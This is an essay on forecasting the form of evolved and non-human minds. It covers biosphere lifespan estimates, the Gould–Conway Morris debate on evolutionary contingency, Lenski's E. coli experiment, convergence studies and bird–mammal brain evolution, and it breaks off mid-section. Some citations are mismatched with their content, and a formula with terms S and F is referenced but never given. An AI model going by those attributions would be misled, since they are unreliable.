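# Predicting the form of evolved intelligence, and how far to trust forecasts of non-human minds

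## What a forecast of a non-human mind would have to say

Biologists, astronomers, philosophers and novelists have tried to predict what minds might be like in the very distant future, or on planets where life has had longer to develop than on Earth. Some claim only that any intelligent creature will need senses and a memory, while others describe hands, languages and political systems. Before judging these claims, it helps to settle what the forecaster means by intelligence, which part of a mind the forecast covers, and how detailed it is.

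### The time available

Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and life has existed on it for perhaps four billion years. The Sun will swell into a red giant in roughly 5 billion years. Plants, and the animals that depend on them, will struggle to survive much earlier, because the Sun brightens steadily as it ages. The timing depends largely on carbon dioxide. Warmth speeds up the chemical weathering of rock, which removes carbon dioxide from the air. If that effect is strong, plants eventually starve for lack of carbon dioxide, but if it is weak, the gas stays in the air and the heat kills them instead.

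Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, ran a three-dimensional climate model with strong and weak weathering. Under strong weathering, carbon dioxide falls to 10 parts per million, the conventional limit for plants such as maize, in 1.35 billion years. Some plants might survive down to 1 part per million, a level reached in 1.84 billion years. Under weak weathering, Earth becomes too hot for any land plant after 1.87 billion years. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, estimate that the biosphere, or at least its land plants, will last another 1.0 to 1.9 billion years. On those figures, roughly 70 to 80 per cent of the time available for evolution on Earth, counted from the planet's formation, has already passed.

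Haqq-Misra and Wolf recount that James Lovelock and Michael Whitfield calculated in 1982 that photosynthetic life had 100 million years left, and that Ken Caldeira and James Kasting raised the estimate to between 0.9 and 1.5 billion in 1992. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (Graham and colleagues, 2024) raised it to 1.86 billion. The estimate grew more than tenfold in about forty years, mostly because researchers revised their views of what plants can tolerate and how rock weathers. It changed this much even though it rests on fairly well-understood physics and chemistry, and forecasts of minds have much less to rest on.

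Given these dates, anyone who describes minds three billion years from now also has to place them on another planet, or assume that somebody left Earth or kept it habitable.

The British writer Olaf Stapledon made an early attempt at this scale. In his novel *Last and First Men* (1930), a member of the last human species narrates two billion years of human history, through a long succession of species. Matthew De Abaitua, in *The Man Who Saw Humanity From Two Billion Years Away*, traces the idea to a day on the Welsh coast when Stapledon saw a colony of seals and suddenly imagined the whole human future. The book is still interesting partly because Stapledon thought hard about how different a mind could be, and in which respects.

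### Intelligence, mind and consciousness

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter examined more than 70 definitions of intelligence from psychology and computer science, according to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), and looked for what they had in common. They summarized the result in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007): "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, such as a crab, a person or a robot. The definition includes goals because an agent without an objective would give an observer nothing to measure, as *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* points out. Because it also requires a wide range of environments, a program that can only solve calculus problems scores low, however well it solves them.

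*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) deliberately leaves senses, bodies and materials out of its definition of intelligence, because narrower measures can mislead. Rats learn some relationships far more easily by smell than through their other senses, so a visual puzzle may underrate a rat. An IQ score only ranks a person within a human population. If the measure were number of offspring, bacteria might rank as the most intelligent life on Earth. But two agents with the same score on such a general measure can be completely different inside, so a forecaster who predicts only that future minds will be more intelligent has said almost nothing about their form.

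"Mind" is a wider term, covering everything that goes on when a creature perceives, remembers, wants and decides, along with whatever it feels, if it feels anything. Researchers disagree about where minds begin. Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition spaces*, treat cognition as a matter of degree that starts with single cells, whereas others reserve the term for systems with particular machinery, such as a nervous system. The disagreement matters less here because most long-range forecasts concern creatures that would count as having minds on either view.

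Consciousness is having any experience at all. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, using the example of a bat, wrote that there is something it is like to be a conscious creature. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth writes that intelligence is mainly about doing, while consciousness is mostly about being. He thinks people conflate the two because they themselves have both.

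Whether intelligence and consciousness can be separated at high levels of ability is less clear. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) gives the counterexample of a calculus program, which beats most people at calculus but which few would call conscious. That program isn't intelligent in Legg and Hutter's sense, though, so it shows only that one skill can exist without experience. On the other side, one consideration in the expert survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) was that intelligence beyond a certain level suffices for consciousness by default. Evidence from animals doesn't easily settle the question either. As *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out, people judge which animals are conscious partly by how clever the animals seem, so citing clever, conscious animals as evidence that the two go together is somewhat circular. A careful forecaster therefore makes separate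 claims about intelligence and consciousness.

### Five layers of form

People arguing about the "form" of future minds may mean different things by the word, so it helps to split it into five layers: body and material, organisation, cognitive abilities, goals, and experience. Stapledon's fictional Martians are a good test of this scheme because he worked out every layer.

| Layer | What the forecaster has to settle | Humans | Stapledon's Martians |
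|---|---|---|---|
| Body and material | What the creature consists of and how its parts connect | A continuous body of cells, with nerves | A cloud of microscopic floating units in radio contact |
| Organisation | One individual, a colony or a network | Separate individuals | Separate "cloudlets" that sometimes wake as a single planetary mind |
| Cognitive abilities | What it can perceive, learn and work out | Language, science, philosophy | Advanced physics and chemistry, no interest in philosophy |
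| Goals | What it tries to bring about | Survival, love, status, curiosity and much else | Survival, curiosity and the advancement of the race, with no sexual love |
| Experience | Whether it feels anything, and what | Yes | Yes, though they deny that solid creatures feel anything |

Stapledon's Martians have very strange bodies but mostly familiar motives. He knew this, and called the Martian mind "different, yet at bottom identical" to the terrestrial one. Whether the Martians count as alien therefore depends on which trait is being compared.

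Real cases also show the layers varying separately. Researchers call networks whose parts move about "liquid brains" and those whose parts stay put "solid brains". *An AI Theory of Mind Will Enhance Our Collective Intelligence* (2024) sorts cognitive networks by that property and, separately, by whether they have neurons. An ant colony is liquid and its members have neurons. A slime mould has no neurons, but it can link food sources in a maze by short routes. Solé and colleagues add that the walls of the maze help solve the problem, which makes it hard to say exactly where the problem-solver ends. Organisation can vary even when the material stays the same. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (2026), a report on hypothetical giant minds around black holes, distinguishes a single integrated mind from a loose ecosystem of many smaller ones. The parts of experience may also vary separately. Shanahan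 (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, suggests that engineers might build a machine that is aware of its surroundings but cannot suffer.

The layers are not fully independent, though. In *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), the biologist Ricard Solé argues that navigating a changing world pushes mobile organisms such as ants towards more general intelligence, and that rooted plants need it less. If he is right, knowing whether an organism's body can move gives some evidence about its abilities.

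### The grain of a forecast

The grain of a forecast is how detailed the predicted feature is. Take the most intelligent creature descended from present-day life on Earth, one billion years from now, and assume that there is one. A forecaster could make the same sort of claim about it at three grains:

- Coarse: it can model its surroundings, meaning that it keeps some internal record of the world and uses it to anticipate what comes next.
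- Medium: it can model its surroundings, and it is a single individual with one central organ for the job.
- Fine: all of the above, and it has two hands and speaks.

Call the added features A, B and C. The probability of the fine claim is then

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

Suppose, for illustration, that the three factors are 0.95, 0.5 and 0.02. The coarse claim then has a probability of 95 per cent, the medium claim about 48 per cent, and the fine claim about 1 per cent. With any other numbers, the fine claim still could not be more probable than the coarse one, because the coarse claim is true in every future in which the fine claim is true.

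Coarse claims are therefore safer, but a forecast has to risk being wrong to be useful, and some coarse claims carry almost no risk. The coarse claim above comes close to repeating the definition of intelligence, because an agent that achieves goals in a wide range of environments more or less has to anticipate things.

The word "assume" also matters, because whether a billion-year-old descendant exists is a separate question from what it would be like. The probability that one exists could be small even if forecasters knew exactly what such a creature would be like.

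The specificity of a forecast also affects real disputes. The hard-steps model holds that human origins depended on several very improbable transitions. Mills and colleagues argue that the evolution of "human analogues" may have been more predictable than that model allows, but they do not claim that *Homo sapiens* in particular was inevitable. The palaeontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Simon Conway Morris disagreed over whether a rerun of evolution would produce anything like us, partly because they disagreed about how similar something must be to count as "like us".

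### Predicting, explaining and imagining

A prediction is a claim about an outcome that nobody knows yet, ideally with a probability and a date. An explanation accounts for an outcome after it has happened. Imagining means describing a possibility in enough detail to think about it, without claiming that it is likely.

A good explanation of an event may not have allowed anyone to predict it. Most palaeontologists explain the end of the large dinosaurs by an asteroid strike, but a naturalist who had spent a lifetime studying dinosaurs would have had no grounds for forecasting it. Eyes are easier to forecast. Mills and colleagues cite an estimate that image-forming eyes evolved perhaps 40 different times. The explanation that light carries useful information about distant objects covers many separate cases, so it gives a forecaster some reason to expect eyes on other well-lit planets.

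Stapledon described *Last and First Men* as an attempt at myth, and wrote in its preface that prophecy was "certainly futile, save in the simplest matters". In the plot, England and France go to war within a century of the First World War. This did not happen, but it would be unfair to count it as a failed prediction, because he chose his events for their effect on the reader. It is more tempting to make the opposite mistake and think a two-billion-year story probable because it is coherent. Imagination can still help forecasters by suggesting possibilities, since they can give an explicit probability only to a possibility that someone has thought of.

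### Three kinds of mind, one history of life

In 1984 the philosopher Aaron Sloman coined the phrase "the space of possible minds". Shanahan explains that this space includes the minds of Earth's animals, extraterrestrial minds, minds that could have evolved but never did, and every kind of artificial mind people might build. Long-range forecasters mostly write about minds that evolved, minds that descend from us, and minds that somebody built. The evidence about these three kinds is very uneven.

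Evolved minds on Earth are by far the best documented, and biologists can study apes, crows, octopuses and ants directly. There is no evidence of evolved minds elsewhere. Astronomers have found no sign of technological life, but Mills and colleagues note that searches have covered little of a very large search space, so finding nothing is only weak evidence that no such life exists.

Our descendants might be biological or they might be postbiological, meaning that they come from living beings but no longer run on evolved biology. A forecaster has no specimen of either to study, but can extrapolate from human history or reason from physics about what is possible. The idea of giant minds around black holes comes from the second method.

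Built minds exist, at least if intelligence is enough for a mind. Seth grants that AI systems are intelligent in some form, because they do things, but finds it much harder to say whether they have any experience. In *Futures with Digital Minds* the median respondent put the probability that a computer could in principle have experience at 90 per cent, though this is expert opinion rather than observation. People also disagree about how foreign the existing systems are. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites the AI researcher Jakub Pachocki, who calls advanced AI an "alien mind" and says that no single scale can compare it with a human one, but the paper also discusses the view that a chatbot's assistant character can be analysed in roughly human psychological terms. Built minds are especially useful for this subject because people made forecasts about them before they existed, and anyone can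 now compare those forecasts with the systems themselves. However, they are not a second, independent origin of mind, because humans designed them and trained the language models largely on human writing. An AI system that outlived its makers would arguably count as a descendant as well.

Forecasting non-human minds is difficult mainly because biologists know only one history of life. Crows and octopuses share ancestors with us, so they are not separate trials the way creatures on two planets would be. One history proves that minds like ours are possible, but it can't show how often they would evolve if life began again.

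Solé and colleagues meet the same problem when they try to map the space of minds. They place cells, swarms, brains and robots in relative positions on axes such as spatial and computational complexity, and they find clusters with large empty regions in between. Those gaps may contain forms that physics forbids, forms that evolution could have reached but didn't, or forms that no engineer has tried yet. For creatures without nervous systems, they think most of the empty space is possible but unrealised. This is a reasonable interpretation, but nobody can check it gap by gap with only one biosphere to study. A second biosphere that arose independently would help researchers start to distinguish forbidden forms from untried ones, but nobody has found one yet.

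## Does evolution repeat itself?

Biologists have no second biosphere to study, so they ask what would happen if life on Earth evolved again. Stephen Jay Gould made this thought experiment famous in *Wonderful Life* (1989). He imagined rewinding the history of life like a tape, erasing everything after some early point, and letting it run again. He thought any replay would take "a pathway radically different from the road actually taken". If he was right, minds on Earth are a poor guide to minds on other planets. Simon Conway Morris, who had studied some of the same fossils, came to believe that something very like a human was inevitable.

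### Gould's argument from the Cambrian

The philosophers Powell and Mariscal (2015) analyse Gould's reasoning in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*. It starts in the Cambrian period, more than 500 million years ago, when most of today's major animal groups arose, and it runs roughly like this:

1. Cambrian seas contained a great many basic animal designs, or body plans, including some that look bizarre today.
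2. Only some of them survived, and no biologist could have picked the survivors in advance from their anatomy, their way of life or their prominence at the time.
3. Survival was therefore close to a lottery, and another draw would have produced other winners.
4. An established body plan limits what its descendants can become.
5. All later animal life, including the human mind, therefore depends on who won the lottery.

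One of the survivors was *Pikaia*, a small creature that may have been an ancestor of the vertebrates. If it had died out and the stranger-looking *Opabinia* had survived, there might be no fish, birds or people. Gould doubted that humans would appear again in a thousand replays. He made similar arguments about later events, such as the extinction of the dinosaurs and the survival of the fishes that gave rise to four-limbed animals.

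Even if nobody could have predicted which Cambrian animals would survive, the survivors may not have been merely lucky. *Pikaia*, for example, may have had some advantage that doesn't show in a fossil. Palaeontologists have also reclassified many of the odd Cambrian animals as early relatives of living groups, such as *Hallucigenia*, which is related to velvet worms. This seems to weaken the claim that the Cambrian was unusually rich in designs, but Powell and Mariscal argue that it doesn't help Gould's opponents, because the best designs can only win in every replay if there is a wide range of designs for them to beat. The fossils therefore leave the question open, and most of the later debate has been about how tightly an inherited body plan limits later evolution.

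### Conway Morris's reply from convergence

In 1985 Conway Morris wrote that a rerun of early animal evolution might have produced wiwaxiids, an extinct Cambrian group, instead of molluscs. Gould quoted the remark in his book. By 2010 Conway Morris was arguing, in *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable*, that evolution has surprisingly few options.

Conway Morris's main evidence is convergence, the independent evolution of similar forms or functions in separate lineages. Bacteria and archaea, the two main groups of simple cells, each evolved a rotating motor for swimming. Some single-celled plankton have a camera-type eye. Another single-celled organism, *Haplozoon*, lives in the guts of worms and has evolved the shape of a tapeworm, with segments and structures for holding on. Flight evolved at least twice, and possibly four times, among the theropods, the dinosaur group that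 includes the ancestors of birds. Conway Morris reasons that if separate lineages keep evolving the same few solutions, there are probably only a few that work, and they would evolve again in a replay.

He adds that the great transitions in the history of life needed less novelty than people assume. Sponges have no nerves, but they have many of the proteins that other animals' nerve cells use to receive signals from each other. The sodium channels that let nerve cells fire have also evolved separately in single-celled organisms and in bacteria. He thinks a nervous system was never very improbable, because so many of its parts already existed.

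Theropods may have been likely to produce fliers, but this argument leaves open how likely theropods themselves were. Conway Morris partly sees this gap, and answers that an older reptile called *Effigia* evolved a strikingly similar build. However, *Effigia* and the dinosaurs belonged to the same larger group of reptiles, so his answer doesn't show how likely that group was. Similarly, the sponge example suggests that nerves were likely to evolve in a creature that already had the right proteins, but we still don't know how likely such a creature was. Conway Morris concedes that the origin of the genes that lay out animal bodies remains obscure. In an earlier book, *Life's Solution* (2003), he had argued that something like a human was inevitable, but the 2010 article ends just as it reaches cognition.

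### What "contingent" means

Gould and Conway Morris could both be right about many of their examples, because "contingent" has several meanings. Powell and Mariscal call an outcome merely contingent if it depends on something that might not have happened, however likely that thing was. For example, life on Earth depends on nucleic acids such as DNA, but these may form readily when asteroids strike, in which case they are probably common in the universe. An outcome is radically contingent if it depends on events absent from the vast majority of alternative histories. Almost everything is merely contingent, so Gould's thesis is only worth arguing about in its radical form. The opposing thesis, robust replicability, holds that similar outcomes would arise from widely different starting points.

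On this reading, the dispute is about how often an outcome would appear across all the possible histories that start from a given situation. Gould claims that, starting from the early Cambrian, most of the outcomes that interest biologists would appear in almost none of those histories. Defenders of robust replicability claim that many of these outcomes would appear in a large share of them, and that this would remain true even if the starting situation were very different.

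How likely a trait is to evolve can depend heavily on the starting point. Eyes might be almost certain to evolve on any planet with complex animals, even if complex animals themselves are unlikely to evolve.

Low frequency is also different from unpredictability, although Gould often conflated the two. If an astronomer in the age of dinosaurs had seen the asteroid coming and correctly forecast the rise of the mammals, that rise would still have been radically contingent, because in most histories no such asteroid arrives at that moment. Determinism doesn't settle how contingent an outcome is either, because it guarantees the same result only for an exact replay, not for histories that start slightly differently.

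An outcome can be rare among lineages and still be likely to occur at least once in most histories. Most of the roughly 70 lineages with simple eyespots have never evolved an eye with a lens. But if, for illustration, 100 lineages each had an independent 5 per cent chance of evolving one, the probability that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4 per cent. A forecaster could then be confident that a planet would have lensed eyes without knowing which animals would have them.

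The answer depends just as much on how finely we describe the outcome. Gould accepted that physical laws constrain the general forms of organisms, and said that the question was "one of scale, or level of focus". Powell and Mariscal think he would readily have agreed that fast swimmers evolve streamlined bodies everywhere. He insisted only that contingency dominates at the level of detail biologists care about. They object that he never explained why universal constraints should be less interesting than details. Those constraints are more useful than the details for forecasting minds on other planets.

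The philosopher John Beatty drew a further distinction in *Replaying Life's Tape* (2006). Sometimes Gould meant that the same starting point can lead to different outcomes, which Beatty calls the unpredictability sense. At other times he meant that different starting points lead to different outcomes, because the past leaves a mark that natural selection can't erase. Beatty calls this causal dependence and contrasts it with a marble at the bottom of a bowl, where you can't tell from its position where on the side it started. Whales, unlike the marble, still show where they started. They have no hind legs, like fish, but they carry small remnants of a pelvis because their ancestors walked.

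*Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon*, a study of bacterial evolution, opens with a passage from *Wonderful Life* that contains both senses of contingency. Gould writes of "an unpredictable sequence of antecedent states", and then says that the result depends on "everything that came before". The two ideas are compatible, and together they imply that earlier events were needed for an outcome but did not guarantee it. But testing unpredictability requires many runs from the same start, while testing causal dependence requires runs from different starts.

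### Close relatives and distant ones

The *Anolis* lizards of the Caribbean provide something like a natural version of the second kind of test. They live on Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico, and no species lives on more than one of these islands. Yet each island has its own short-legged species that creeps along twigs, a long-legged species that runs on tree trunks and the ground, and two further types that live on other parts of trees. Jonathan Losos and colleagues, who analysed the pattern in 1998, took it as evidence against Gould, and Beatty agreed.

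Powell and Mariscal disagree, I think rightly for the purpose at hand.

The lizards on all four islands descend from very similar ancestors, with nearly the same genes and the same way of building a body, so S in the formula hardly varied. F seems to be high when evolution starts with an *Anolis* lizard on a Caribbean island, but we can't infer from these islands whether it would be high in a replay from the Cambrian.

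Biologists call it parallelism when a trait evolves repeatedly in lineages that share the developmental machinery that makes it likely. Parallelism is weak evidence against Gould because his own view predicts it. If inherited body plans restrict what can evolve, related animals should keep evolving the same traits. Gould himself cited crustaceans, which have repeatedly turned front walking legs into feeding limbs through the same inherited developmental pathways. Powell and Mariscal call such cases "Gouldian repetition" when the shared machinery could easily have been different.

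Geneticists can directly trace the shared genes behind repeated evolution in sticklebacks, small fish that have colonised lakes many times. *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* (Orgogozo, 2015) describes a survey of 13 populations that had evolved a smaller pelvis. In nine of them, researchers found separate deletions in the same short stretch of DNA, which switches on a gene called *Pitx1* in the developing pelvis. The other four had no deletion there, so even close relatives don't always evolve the same trait through the same genetic change.

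Counting repetitions is therefore a poor way to estimate how often something would evolve in a replay. Insects and spiders have evolved to look like ants more than 70 times, but none of those cases could have happened if ants had not evolved first. Catalogues of repeated evolution are also biased. Orgogozo reports that 111 genes account for 611 of 1,008 known cases in which researchers have tied an evolutionary change to a gene. However, researchers tend to start by checking genes that earlier studies have implicated, and the catalogue leaves out the cases where that guess failed.

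A few repetitions in very distant lineages are stronger evidence that evolution is predictable than dozens among close relatives. Insects have evolved drum-like ears more than 20 times, on their bodies, wings and legs, and vertebrates evolved a structurally similar ear through very different developmental mechanisms. This suggests that the physics of sound favours a vibrating membrane whatever the animal's body plan.

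Even distant relatives such as flies and mice can share developmental genes, though. Both use a gene called *Pax-6* to start building an eye. Powell and Mariscal still don't count eyes as another Gouldian repetition, because the common ancestor of flies and mice probably had light-sensitive cells and *Pax-6* but no complex eye, and experiments on the gene suggest that it doesn't determine the particular arrangement of lens and retina. It is still an open question whether light-sensitive cells would themselves evolve in most replays.

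Powell and Mariscal propose judging each case by how specific the repeated trait is, how independently it evolved, and how widespread the conditions for it are likely to be. Applied to some of their examples, this gives very different results:

| Repeated outcome | Specific? | Independent? | Conditions it needs | Weight against Gould |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Anolis* body types | Very | No | An *Anolis*-like ancestor | Very little |
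| Red, trumpet-shaped hummingbird flowers | Very | Probably not | Nectar-feeding birds | Very little |
| Streamlined bodies | Not very | Yes | Sturdy animals that swim | Little, since Gould would accept it |
| Image-forming eyes | Fairly | Largely | Light, and cells that detect it | Among the strongest cases |

Forecasters can easily slip from one row to another. The palaeontologist George McGhee predicted that any large, fast swimmers in the ocean of Jupiter's moon Europa would be streamlined, and would therefore look very similar to a porpoise or a shark. Streamlining is a safe, coarse forecast, but the close resemblance to a porpoise or shark is a much riskier one. Squid are also streamlined, yet they have little else in common with sharks except their eyes. Only vertebrates have evolved the full dolphin-like shape.

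### Twelve populations of bacteria

Biologists can repeat evolution experiments with bacteria, though they can't rerun the Cambrian. In 1988 Richard Lenski started an experiment with twelve initially identical populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. According to *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli*, the populations have now evolved for more than 70,000 generations. The bacteria live on a small supply of glucose, but their medium also contains plenty of citrate, which was originally included because it binds iron. *E. coli* normally can't use citrate as food when oxygen is present, so any mutant that could would have a large food supply to itself.

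For more than 30,000 generations, no mutant that could eat citrate became established in any of the twelve populations. Citrate-eaters appeared in one population at around 31,500 generations. They became dominant after generation 33,000, and the population grew several-fold. Some bacteria that couldn't eat citrate survived alongside them.

The delay had two plausible explanations. The change might have needed one extremely rare mutation, which could have occurred in any of the populations at any time. Or it might have needed a more ordinary mutation that only worked in bacteria that already had certain other mutations. Blount, Borland and Lenski (*Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, 2008) tested these explanations using the experiment's frozen samples. They revived bacteria from different points in the successful population's history and let them evolve again. If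 the change needed only one rare mutation, early and late bacteria should have been equally likely to produce citrate-eaters.

In his dissertation, *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, Blount (2011) reports that no citrate-eaters appeared among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells grown from 60 clones of the first 15,000 generations. Clones from later generations were significantly more likely to produce them, though still rarely. Something in the population's earlier history had made the innovation more likely to evolve.

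The experiment therefore supports both of Beatty's senses of contingency. Identical populations in identical conditions had different outcomes, and the successful population's outcome depended on its past. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) noted that after 30 years only one population in twelve had evolved the trait. *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (Minnich and Hovde, 2025) confirmed that no other population had evolved it since.

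One success in twelve is not very rare by Gould's standards, since he was talking about outcomes that might not appear in a thousand replays. It is also a very rough estimate, because one success in twelve independent trials gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.2 to 38 per cent for the true frequency. The single history of life on Earth leaves far more uncertainty than twelve controlled replays do.

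Minnich and Hovde question whether the result shows the kind of contingency Gould described. Their group had obtained citrate-eating *E. coli* by selecting for the trait directly, and found mutations equivalent to those in Lenski's population. This suggests that the long wait depended partly on the conditions in Lenski's flasks. But those conditions don't explain the difference between early and late clones, because Blount and colleagues were comparing bacteria from the same population.

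Conway Morris accepts that the contingency was genuine but calls it "of only parochial relevance". Most other microbes can use citrate, and *E. coli* in the wild sometimes can too, thanks to genes carried on small loops of DNA called plasmids. He is considering whether some bacteria somewhere will eat citrate, which looks close to certain and which a forecaster could safely have predicted. The prospects of one particular population depend on its history, so a forecaster would have had little hope of predicting them.

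Other laboratory experiments have found much more repetition. Orgogozo describes one in which researchers grew 115 populations of *E. coli* at 42.2°C for 2,000 generations. They found more than 1,000 mutations, but most seemed to affect only two molecular pathways. In another, eight populations of yeast evolved with very little sulfate, and all 16 sequenced clones had changes to the same sulfate-transporting gene. Repetition therefore depends on the trait as well as the organism. Both experiments favored adjustments to systems the cells already had, whereas eating citrate gave cells a new way to live.

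This evidence bears only weakly on how animals evolve over hundreds of millions of years. At 25 years per generation, 70,000 human generations would take 1.75 million years, a tiny fraction of the time since the Cambrian. The flasks contain no predators and no changing climate, and populations that reliably evolve the nearest good solution in the short term might still diverge in the long term. Experiments also can't reproduce some of the most important events. Complex cells got their mitochondria, which supply them with energy, when one cell came to live inside another, and Orgogozo doubts that any experiment could run long enough to repeat this. Lenski's bacteria show that history can matter even in identical environments, but not how often it mattered in the evolution of body plans.

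### What makes convergence predictable

More recent researchers have tried to work out when to expect repetition. In *Phenotypic complexity determines the predictability of molecular convergence*, Jiang, Pennell and Sallan (2026) used computer simulations to study whether lineages that evolve the same trait should also end up using their genes in the same way.

Each simulated lineage had 50 regulatory genes, which control the activity of other genes. Its gene programme was a list X of 50 activity levels. A fixed table of numbers, C, specified how much each gene affected each trait, and natural selection pushed the traits towards a target z. A perfectly adapted lineage therefore had to satisfy

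CX = z.

Every trait under selection adds one equation. Suppose there are two genes, with values x₁ and x₂. If selection requires only that x₁ + x₂ = 10, there are endless solutions, such as 3 and 7 or 5 and 5. If it also requires that x₁ − x₂ = 2, the only solution is 6 and 4. In the same way, lineages have many ways to reach a simple target, but very few once the target has nearly as many requirements as there are genes.

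Jiang and colleagues ran 20 lineages at a time and varied the number of traits under selection. When the lineages started with different gene programmes, more complex targets generally made them end up more alike. When they all started with the same programme, the differences between them grew with complexity up to a medium level, then shrank. Lineages with many traits under selection were less well adapted at the end, especially beyond 20 traits. When the researchers let the table C evolve as well, the lineages had more freedom and converged less.

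Biologists often explain why distantly related animals share eye genes such as *Pax-6* by supposing that a common ancestor had a simple precursor of an eye. The simulations suggest that separate lineages could also arrive at similar gene programmes because so few programmes can perform a demanding function. If so, shared genes would not by themselves show that eyes were a Gouldian repetition.

The result is a limited guide to other planets. All the simulated lineages had the same 50 genes and started with the same table of effects, so even the different starting points had much in common. There is no reason to expect life elsewhere to share these features. The researchers also chose the target, so their model shows how lineages reach a complex trait once selection favours it, but not how often selection would favour the same complex trait.

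Tobler, Greenway and Kelley (2026), in *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression*, studied ten lineages of small livebearing fishes that had independently colonised springs full of hydrogen sulfide, a gas poisonous to most animals even at very low concentrations. The lineages span more than 40 million years of divergence. They compared the activity of 11,390 genes in the gills of these fishes and of relatives from ordinary water, and counted the genes whose activity had shifted convergently in each of the 45 possible pairs of spring lineages.

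The counts ranged from 0 to 412. Pairs from more similar springs had converged more. The estimated effect of environmental difference was −0.34 (95 per cent interval −0.51 to −0.17). Closely related pairs had not clearly converged more than distant ones. The estimated effect of evolutionary distance was 0.13 (−0.22 to 0.44), so a moderate effect in either direction is still possible.

Much of the variation in how these fishes evolved went along with differences in temperature, acidity, climate and other conditions among the sulfide springs, so it may not be due to chance. Tobler and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation. They also point out that sulfide disrupts a very ancient part of the cell's energy system, which may leave all these fishes with similar options, and that gills may be a special case because they touch the poisonous water directly. The fishes also all belong to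 one family, so on Powell and Mariscal's view their similarities are weak evidence of what would happen if evolution were replayed from the Cambrian.

The study also found that three of the species, which live in the same spring, have converged strongly in gene activity, but earlier work found little evidence of convergence in their DNA sequences. Biologists could reasonably call the same adaptation repeatable or contingent, depending on whether they measured gene activity or DNA sequences.

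### Which features look repeatable

The evidence supports some conditional forecasts about bodies. If a planet has large animals that swim fast, they will probably be streamlined. If it has light and active animals with light-sensitive cells, some of them will probably have eyes that form images, and camera-type and compound eyes are both reasonable guesses. Forecasts of a backbone, four limbs or five-fingered hands have much less support, because all the animals with these features inherited them from a shared ancestor.

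The evidence is thinner for the other layers of form. Many-celled bodies have evolved separately in several groups, including some bacteria, but this isn't evidence of whether an intelligent creature would be an individual or a colony. Cognitive abilities have also converged in some distantly related animals, and need to be examined separately. Goals such as avoiding predators and keeping a workable body temperature are probably very widespread, but they are so vague that almost any animal would have them. None of the cases in this debate is direct evidence about experience, because biologists identify convergence from bodies, genes and behaviour.

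How much the evidence helps also depends on where the forecast starts. Someone predicting life on another planet can't assume it has lizards, beetles or vertebrates, and so should rely on convergence between very distant lineages. Parallelism becomes useful for predicting the next few million years on Earth, because the starting point is existing animals. If a new Caribbean island acquired trees and a population of *Anolis* lizards, for example, it would be reasonable to predict that a short-legged twig species would evolve there.

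## How often intelligence has evolved on Earth, and what that shows

Mammals, birds and octopuses all include species that can solve unfamiliar problems, and their last common ancestor was probably a tiny worm that could not. Intelligence of some kind has therefore evolved on Earth more than once. Optimists about intelligent life on other planets tend to cite these animals, while pessimists reply that only one species has ever built a radio telescope. To weigh these arguments, we need to know how independently these animals evolved their intelligence, and how much we can infer from an event that has happened only once.

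### Birds and mammals

Ravens plan for the future, crows count and use tools, and chickadees keep track of tens of thousands of hidden seeds. Yet according to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025), anatomists in the first half of the twentieth century assumed that birds were not very clever because they have no neocortex, the outer sheet of a mammal's brain. The neocortex has six orderly layers of neurons, and people depend on it for language and reasoning. Birds instead have clusters of neurons with no visible layers. Onur Güntürkün, who studies brain structure, told the magazine that a bird with a 10-gram brain can do much the same things as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram one.

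In the 1960s the neuroanatomist Harvey Karten mapped the connections in pigeons' brains and found that a region called the dorsal ventricular ridge had circuits much like those of the mammalian neocortex. He concluded in 1969 that birds and mammals had inherited these circuits from their last common ancestor, a lizard-like animal that lived about 320 million years ago. Luis Puelles later compared embryos. The ridge and the neocortex grow from different parts of the pallium, a forebrain region that all vertebrates have, so he thought they had evolved separately. Both had good evidence, but biologists couldn't agree on whether similar adult wiring or similar embryonic development reveals shared ancestry.

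In February 2025 the journal *Science* published three studies that approached the question with newer methods. Two of them concern a circuit with three groups of neurons. Input neurons receive sensory signals through the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. Integrating neurons combine the signals, and output neurons send the result to other parts of the brain.

Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues tested whether different animals build this circuit in the same order (*Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, 2025). They injected chick and gecko embryos at early, middle and late stages with a chemical that dividing cells take up into their DNA, which marks the neurons that form soon afterwards. This showed when each station's neurons formed, and the researchers compared that order with the known order in mice.

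In the chick's ridge, the neurons that formed first became input neurons. In the mouse neocortex, other neurons form before the input neurons do, and the integrating neurons form last. Birds also have a second sensory region, the hyperpallium, which grows from the same part of the embryo as the neocortex. There, when a neuron formed had no clear connection with its eventual function. The geckos resembled mice in one region and chicks in another, but this comparison used only eight gecko embryos and no statistical tests.

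The team then compared gene activity in 3,123 early-forming neurons from each species. Excitatory neurons, which make other neurons more likely to fire, differed greatly between species. They fell into six groups, and in four of these more than 85 per cent of the cells came from a single species. None of the four groups of inhibitory neurons, which reduce activity, was so dominated by one species.

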